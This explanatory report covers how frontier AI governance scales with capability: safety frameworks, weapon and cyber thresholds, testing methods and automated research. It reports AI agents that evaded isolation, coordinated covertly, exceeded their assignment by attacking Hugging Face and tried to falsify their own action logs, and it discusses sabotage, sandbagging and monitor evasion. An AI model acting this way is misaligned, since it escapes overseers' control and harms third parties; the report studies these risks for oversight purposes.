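# How governance and responsibility should change as frontier AI becomes more capable

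## What capability levels are and why rules are tied to them

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and agreements that control how firms build and use the most capable AI models. A frontier model, made by a frontier developer, is at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate software, whereas older systems each did one job. Since 2023, many developers, governments and researchers have favoured an approach in which a developer's duties grow with what its model can do. For example, a system that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon needs many precautions that a program that only plays chess does not. People disagree about whether the developer should be the one to judge when those precautions are sufficient.

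Frontier AI developers mostly lack the decades of data from accidents and trials that makers of cars and medicines use to estimate danger. Their systems often have capabilities that no earlier system had, which makes the risks especially hard to assess, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance*.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run that data through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the strengths of the network's internal connections until it has acquired broad knowledge. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough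 hardware can run the model. In post-training, developers reward useful answers and penalise bad ones, alternating this with tests. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, deploy the resulting system, and continue to monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Someone could stop the process at almost any of these stages. A developer can delay a training run until its security is good enough, or test a half-trained model and stop there. It can finish the model and still withhold it from its own staff. It can allow internal deployment, meaning use within the company, often before any public release. Outsiders know very little about this stage. The last choice is how to release the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights private and give customers access through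 a website or a programming interface, so they can restrict or withdraw the model later. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

A single test at the end of training is not enough, because a model can become more capable later. The same experts found that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A decision that was sound in March may need review in September if the software around the model has improved, even though its weights are the same.

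### The comparison with biological laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms follow biosafety levels, each of which adds stricter precautions to those of the level below. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, loosely modelled its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) on the US version of these standards and called its own levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A capability threshold is a described ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it, and a capability level is the range of ability between two thresholds. Safeguards are any measures that lower risk, from training a model to refuse certain requests to guarding its weights against theft.

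Anthropic's first version set out the following scheme, which the company has since revised.

| Level | What the model can do | Needed to store the weights | Needed before people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to help in practice | Protection against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, refusal training, channels for reporting faults |
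| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Protection that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Automated detection of misuse; intensive expert attempts to break the safeguards |
| ASL-4 | Left open in 2023 | Left open | Left open |

The two right-hand columns cover deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, and containment risks, which arise from merely possessing one. A thief could steal the weights, for example, or a sufficiently autonomous model could escape during internal use. A developer that considers only release will miss containment risks, so Anthropic also attached conditions to training and storage.

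The comparison breaks down at the top of the scale, as Anthropic itself pointed out, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that people have studied, while the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore promised to define the tests for each level before training a model of the level below. For example, it would define the ASL-4 tests before training its first ASL-3 model. Another difference is that a microbiologist usually knows which organism they are handling before choosing a lab, whereas a developer often learns what a model can do only after making it. The 2023 policy partly allowed for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if further work could give it the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the cost of training it.

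### The if-then form

A capability threshold is a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." A developer that cannot put Y in place in time must delay.

His worked example shows how much a usable version has to specify. The "if" describes a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance better than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This threshold is based on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. If the person could already do most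 of the task with textbooks and search engines, the model adds little.

Under the "then" part, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model, or even keep it. But a company that discovers the ability after training already has a model it was not supposed to have. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, with the stronger safeguards required once tests show that a model is getting close to the ability.

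He wrote as an advocate. He had worked on the early versions of the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and had privately urged companies to adopt it. He was also frank about its weak points, several of which come up below.

### How the idea spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September that year. The UK government was preparing the first international AI safety summit for that November, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes how officials had encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. A safety framework, the general name for such a document, is a developer's published policy stating its thresholds, its safeguards and how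 it makes decisions.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed a common set of voluntary commitments. The text, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies would continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judged that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy it at all. At the same summit, 27 governments agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

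*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine used capability thresholds; the exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These counts exclude signatories that had produced no framework. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six of these, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

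The companies' frameworks share an outline but do not set a common standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve documents against risk-management criteria and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or tell later whether it had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%. The frameworks are also easy to change. The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

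Legislators have started to build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, now law, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, asks them to define risk tiers in terms of capability. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached.

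### The case for grading the rules

The simplest argument for tying rules to capability levels is that strong security and tight limits on use are expensive and get in the way of people with harmless purposes. Applying them to every model wastes effort on systems that could not do much damage, but rules lax enough for those systems are too weak for dangerous ones. Under a graded scheme, most developers do little beyond testing until test results justify more.

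A second argument for conditional rules is that people can agree on them before the evidence of risk arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait for proof may leave the public exposed. Agreeing on a conditional rule in advance eases this dilemma. Karnofsky argued that it also helps politically, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them never can sign the same commitment. The first expects to need real safeguards, and the second expects to pay for little more than tests. Conditional rules also help companies plan, since a developer that forecasts its models will reach a threshold in two years knows when its security team has to be ready.

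Events have given this argument some support. In September 2023, Anthropic guessed that its ASL-3 requirements might start to apply within a year or two. During 2025, several developers announced either that they could no longer rule out that new models had crossed a threshold or that the models had triggered early warning tests. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, and already had written plans to draw on. This does not show that the safeguards were adequate.

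Some harms fit the scheme badly. Karnofsky designed it for dangers that prevention can address and that arrive as a few distinct catastrophes. He thought harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by watching and reacting. Existing frameworks therefore give little attention to unlawful surveillance or sexual images made without consent, and ordinary law has to deal with those. The scheme also does not help with dangers that nobody thought to describe, although some safeguards, such as good security for model weights, would be useful against many threats.

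There is also a dispute about whether capability is the right thing to measure. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, argued that Anthropic should tie its levels to the absolute probability of disaster, as other hazardous industries do. In a survey they cite, the highest tolerated frequency for accidents killing at least a thousand people ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse instead compared the risk from AI with the risk that existed without it. For biological catastrophe, that baseline may be around one event in a hundred years, a hundred times the most lenient figure in the survey. The criticism is fair, because doubling a large risk is worse than doubling a small one. But the probability of disaster also depends on how many people want to cause one and how well society would respond,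 which laboratory tests of a model cannot measure. Testers can at least assess capability, so it serves as a substitute for risk. The Seoul signatories allowed for both approaches, saying only that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

### Who may be responsible, and for what

People who say that responsibility should move away from the developer as models grow more capable may mean any of four responsibilities. The first is assessing what a model can do and what harm could follow. The second is deciding whether to continue training, whether to let staff use the model and whether to release it to the public. The third is checking that the assessment was honest and that the developer did what it promised. The fourth is paying for tests and safeguards beforehand, and for compensation if something goes wrong.

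Several kinds of institution could carry each of these responsibilities. The developer knows the model best and has the most to gain from releasing it. Outside evaluators such as METR have technical skill but generally depend on the developer for access. Government institutes such as the British AI Security Institute can test models and publish advice but cannot compel anyone to act. A regulator can compel action within the limits of its statute. Courts can award damages but usually act only after an injury or a dispute. An international body could set thresholds that bind companies in more than one country. Users, including firms that build products on someone else's model, also carry some responsibility because they choose how to use the model and accept the developer's terms of use.

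The Seoul commitments left nearly everything to developers, who assess their own models, take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and make the decision themselves. They promised to explain how outsiders are involved in checking, "if at all". Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds, external auditors to verify individual test results from ASL-3 upward, and companies to be required to alert the authorities when a model crossed a set line. Karnofsky expected a gradual handover, with voluntary promises first, then industry standards and audits, and regulation perhaps two years after he wrote, once practice had shown which commitments were workable. He did not believe voluntary promises would hold in the long run against large commercial opportunities.

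Payment got the least attention in the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to give their own safety work enough resources, but they did not specify who would compensate the victims if a model passed every threshold test and still caused a disaster.

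## How the dangers change as models become more capable

Some dangers of a capable model come from the people who use it, and others from what the model does by itself. Developers describe each danger with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm, how, and how bad it could be. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has four capability thresholds, covering help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, untrustworthy AI systems in high-stakes work, and automated research.

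OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers weapons and AI research, and adds cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI gives each category two thresholds. A model reaches High when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The table lists OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattacks alongside the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Its last column is an inference from the companies' threat models.

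| Threshold | Who or what could cause harm | Main routes | Earliest point of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | Individuals and small groups with basic technical training | Public use; stolen weights | Release, or theft before it |
| New chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | Well-funded teams | Public use; stolen or altered weights | Release, or theft before it |
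| High cyber ability (OpenAI) | Criminals and other attackers; the model itself | Public use; large-scale internal use | Internal use |
| Critical cyber ability (OpenAI) | A single attacker; the model itself | Public use; internal use; training and testing | Development |
| Untrustworthy AI in high-stakes work (Anthropic) | The model itself | Use inside AI companies, later in government | Internal use |
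| Automated research (Anthropic) | Any user, including a state; company insiders; the model itself | All of the above | Internal use |

Models don't necessarily reach these thresholds in this order. For example, a model may be excellent at programming but mediocre at laboratory advice. Anthropic acknowledged this in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

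The companies' documents also differ on how large a disaster must be for them to cover it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

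### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. There are many such people, so public access is the main worry. When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it said this danger comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model. They are more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model answer almost any forbidden request, than through theft of the weights. The developer can then fix the fault or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied. The harm may also be impossible to contain, because a contagious pathogen can spread to countries the attacker never had in mind, whereas a chemical attack injures people near the release.

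Even a small amount of uplift from a model matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten people a year attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success using textbooks and search engines. The expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a model raises each person's chance to 1%, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade, even though 99% of attempts still fail.

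The general formula multiplies the number of attackers by the increase in each one's chance of success. It assumes that the number of attackers stays the same, but a model that makes an attack look feasible might tempt people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Safeguards, by contrast, reduce the number of attackers who get any help.

The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which hides the difference between known weapons and new ones. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. At present such a team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist from the weapon's design to its release, and if the weapon could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Few groups have these resources. If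 there were only two, and each one's chance of success also rose from 0.1% to 1%, the model would add 0.018 expected catastrophes a year. But if each catastrophe killed ten times as many people as an attack with a known weapon, expected deaths would be twice as high as in the first example.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes a similar danger, and also covers a model that uses connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help. OpenAI warns that a new pathogen of this kind could kill millions and that society would have few defences against it. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and theft is a bigger concern here than with known weapons because a well-funded team is more likely to be able to steal the weights and remove the model's refusals.

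The best direct evidence on novices is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole series, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial therefore provides no evidence that these models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is also a reason not to assume that a model with high scores on written biology questions will help people in the laboratory.

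The trial was too small to rule out the kind of uplift in the invented example. With about 77 people in each group, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% would increase the expected number of successes from 0.08 to 0.8, and the most likely result in both groups would be zero. The models were also more than a year behind those available in late 2026. The trial did not test whether a model could help a team of experts invent a new pathogen, which the higher threshold covers.

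### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber ability concerns the volume of attacks. A model reaches it if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for software flaws that an attacker could use. Criminals already carry out these attacks and look for these flaws, but skilled people are scarce and their time limited. A model that removes this limit could produce far more attacks of familiar kinds, faster than defenders can respond.

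At the Critical threshold, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned that a single person could then cause a catastrophe, for example by breaking into military or industrial systems.

Cyberattacks can spread widely because every organisation that runs the same program has the same flaw. They are often easier to recover from than a pandemic, since engineers can repair the flaw and restore systems from backups. But engineers cannot make stolen data private again or reverse the deaths if an attack shuts down a hospital or a power grid. Models that can find these flaws are also very useful for defence, because a system's owner can use the same model to find them before attackers do.

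OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. By August, it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the higher Critical level, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, after expert testers saw the model find unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The two classifications came less than seven months apart. OpenAI classified Astra itself, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its product.

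Evidence also comes from outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, although most of its attempts failed. In May it reported that a later version succeeded more often.

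A long chain of steps is a harder test than a set of separate puzzles, and a modest gain in reliability at each step can suddenly turn occasional success into routine success. If a model cannot retry, it completes a 32-step chain 19% of the time when it has a 95% chance of getting through each step, and 72% of the time when it has a 99% chance. But the simulated network had no defenders trying to detect and expel the attacker, so the results are much better evidence of what a model might do to a poorly guarded company than to a well-guarded one.

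### The same ability with more independence

*Path to Astra* describes two ways a model with Critical cyber ability could do harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take damaging actions that nobody authorised. The likelihood of the second depends partly on how much people let the model do without asking them.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates ability from independence. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the mental work people do. The paper rates performance by comparison with skilled adults. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow tasks and general ability separately, so a chess program can be superhuman at chess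 and have no general ability.

Their other scale describes autonomy. At the lowest level, a person uses AI as a tool and controls every step. At higher levels, the system is a consultant that people turn to for substantial advice, then a collaborator that shares the work, then an expert that leads while people guide it, and finally an agent that acts by itself. Better performance makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use.

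Consider a model that is good at finding flaws in computer networks. If a security engineer asks it to examine one program and reads the answer, a mistake wastes some of the engineer's time. If the company lets the same model work on a live network overnight, the model may make thousands of changes before anyone looks. Its ability is the same in both cases, but the second is riskier because the model has more access and a person has fewer chances to intervene.

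This causes a problem for rules that depend only on capability, and Anthropic's policy partly allows for it. The policy sets "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for high-stakes work applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These systems need only a "moderate" capacity to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. A developer could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more permissions.

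OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a model's autonomy to help define three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. In the lowest tier, a model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow situations that testers have set up. In the middle tier, it does sustained expert work and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the highest, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works unattended for long periods, and hides its actions well enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the part about self-improvement.

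### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes work concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. The fear is that such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside large AI companies, where a model may help to train its successor and prepare the evidence on whether the successor is safe. The model could deliberately or accidentally insert a hidden flaw or alter that evidence, and the damage would carry over to the next model. Anthropic notes that the sabotage would generally be irreversible only if nobody noticed it, since a company that found it could retrain the model or return to an older one.

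In July 2026 a model did serious harm without a human attacker, though not through the kind of sabotage that Anthropic describes. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The model mainly responsible was a research model it never intended to release. To see what the models could do, OpenAI ran many copies, or agents, on separate tasks in isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have.

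Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software service, and then reached the internet. Over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed".

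The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said a main cause was that they were trying to look up answers online. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither investigation found that they wanted to cause a disaster.

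METR's figures are approximate, because two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable. Their account still supports three parts of Anthropic's threat model. The agents worked towards a goal for days, and some continued after noting that the attack was outside their assignment. Together they did things that none of them could have done alone, which raises the expected harm because a thousand copies that share their discoveries are more dangerous than a thousand working separately. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated they had succeeded in places, though only on a small scale.

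The damage was limited. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of one OpenAI research cluster, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Engineers can replace passwords and rebuild servers, but some agents put private test data in a public dataset, and no one can be sure of recovering every copy.

The later Astra tests suggest that danger does not always rise with ability. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the July test and added security systems as tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the incident, tried to attack them in 56% of runs. Astra, which is better at hacking, never tried to. A developer can evidently train a more capable model to behave better, so what a model can do and what it tends to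 do should be assessed separately. But this was OpenAI's own test, and Anthropic warns that future models may become better at detecting and manipulating such tests, which would make a clean result weaker evidence of good behavior.

### Automated research

The last of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can replace large teams of leading researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research, which it considers the easiest field to assess. Even so, it has revised the threshold's definition twice since the February 2026 rewrite.

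Automated AI research could make all the other dangers arrive closer together. A company might reach the threshold for known weapons this year and expect to reach the one for new weapons in three years, which would normally give it time to prepare. If AI systems did most of the research, those three years might shrink to months. Automated research could become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input.

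A model meets one of the two definitions of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks instead of about twenty, and keeps this up for several months. A ten-week safety review would have finished well before the next generation at the 2024 pace, but at the faster pace two further generations would arrive before the review was complete. OpenAI is concerned that its oversight would then be too slow to find new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

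This threshold also has more possible culprits than any other. Anthropic wants a developer at this level to show that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer should show the same for its own staff, including the chief executive, because insiders may have versions with fewer restrictions than the public product. It should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, even though AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence.

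The effects would be hard to reverse. Switching off a model would not make rivals forget a leaked research method or restore a balance of power that a new weapon has upset. This threshold has no incident or trial comparable to those for hacking and biology, so the case for it depends mostly on reasoning about what faster research would do.

### From release to internal use to development

The danger from known weapons comes mainly from giving many people access to a model, so a check before release can prevent much of it. The check protects less against theft, and it comes too late for a model that could sabotage its developer's research, because the developer may have used the model for months by then. A model with Critical cyber ability can do harm even earlier, during the exercises developers use to train and test it.

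OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model with High capability. For Critical capability, it requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. It also warns that a model with High cyber capability and enough autonomy might get past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk.

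OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that, as of July 2026, the company's monitoring still did not cover all training and testing in which models used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployment and the most advanced training runs. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the models were more dangerous inside OpenAI than they would have been when used by its customers.

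OpenAI has since divided the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. Release still matters because it expands the pool of possible attackers from a company's staff to anyone with an account.

The warning signs before the July attack appeared at the earliest of these stages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security fault in early July did not know how significant the activity was. A legal duty that began at release would not have applied to the model that led the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release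 it.

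## How anyone can tell that a level has been reached

Testers cannot let anyone try to make a weapon with a model's help, so they use safer exercises to infer what the model could do. If they infer wrongly, they can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one, or the reverse.

### From threat to test

Testers begin with the threat model and ask what stops the attacker today. For a known biological weapon, the obstacle might be that a person with an undergraduate degree cannot work out why an experiment has failed. The testers then design a proxy task, a safe exercise that requires the same skill. They might ask the model to find the fault in an experiment on a harmless organism, or watch beginners attempt such experiments with and without its help. Written questions are the easiest proxy to use because a computer can mark them, but they don't test practical laboratory skills.

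Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may score zero on them and still have the knowledge. Testers therefore try to use a version that doesn't refuse, give it the tools an attacker would have, and let it try many times. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A test that allows only one attempt would measure the 10%, which understates how useful the model is to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

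Testers compare the result with a warning line, which they set below the dangerous level to leave a buffer, as Karnofsky suggested. The buffer has to cover any ability the testers failed to draw out and the progress developers will make before the next test. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months and its developer tests every six, the model may complete tasks 2.8 times as long by the next test. A warning line at half the dangerous length would then be too high, because a model just under it could pass the dangerous level before it was tested again.

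Finally, someone has to judge what the results mean, and that depends on what they are trying to prove. Testers can rule a capability out by showing that the model fails an easy task that any dangerous model could do. To rule it in, they have to show that the model succeeds at a hard task that resembles the whole attack. Many models pass the easy task and fail the hard one, so testers can't draw either conclusion. The developers that strengthened their safeguards as a precaution in 2025 had models with these mixed results.

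Failure is also weaker evidence than success. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time would still fail every attempt in about one out of 22 tests of 60 attempts each. But a single verified success proves that the model can do the task at least occasionally.

Because tests leave so much uncertain, METR's November progress report (METR, 2025) described plans to combine them with evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation from trends and information requested from developers. METR also planned to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

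### Where testing breaks down

A test can become too easy to show how capable a model is. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths. In May 2026, METR warned on its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell where it would start to fail, so it can give little more than a lower limit. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to write them and pay experts to spend days on each one. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities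 most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Developers then rely on less conclusive evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

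Another weakness of surveys is that people who feel faster aren't necessarily producing much more of value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR suspected that even these answers were too high.

A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, and it can also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly. Better tools and more attempts will not reveal the ability if the model is holding back. Testers can compare its test results with records of its ordinary work, which are harder to fake, but those records exist only once people have started using the model.

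These difficulties shaped Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic mainly cited competition, since a developer that paused alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead. But it also said it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems are safe, whereas its old policy attached requirements to AI Safety Levels. This lets developers use better tests as they appear, but it also means, as Anthropic conceded, that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

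### What counts as automated research

The threshold for automated AI research is the best example of how to judge whether a level has been reached, because outsiders examined it in unusual depth in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic revised the definition twice, in April and July 2026, and the current wording took effect on 8 July.

Under that wording, a developer can reach the threshold by replacement or by acceleration. Replacement means that its models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for at most about five times the cost. Acceleration means that AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, or Anthropic expects them to improve that fast, and that automating research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

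Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year is one in which a developer trains with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so a developer at double the rate gains that much in one year. Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would raise the rate to only about 1.3 times normal.

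The normal rate needs a definition too. Anthropic compares current progress with two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a company's score on an index of ability normally rises by 10 points a year, and rose by 12 a year over its fastest such period. A rise of 19 points in a year would be 1.9 times the normal rate but less than 1.6 times the fastest.

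Doubling progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra explains why in a post on her own blog, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply a 27-fold improvement (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years' worth of progress in methods. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model that gives labour and computing power equal weight, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour.

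Allowing for uncertainty about these figures, Cotra estimated that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine times to double the overall pace of progress. Easy discoveries would also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she thought the multiplier needed by late 2026 might be about ten.

Direct evidence on researchers' output is too scattered to test this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times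 as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Cotra was struck by how close the staff's figure was to her own estimate. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. Redwood Research had already doubted a smaller claim, of a fourfold gain, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A true fourfold gain would be as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The agreement between Cotra's estimate and the polls is therefore weak evidence, because both could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

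### Just under two in August

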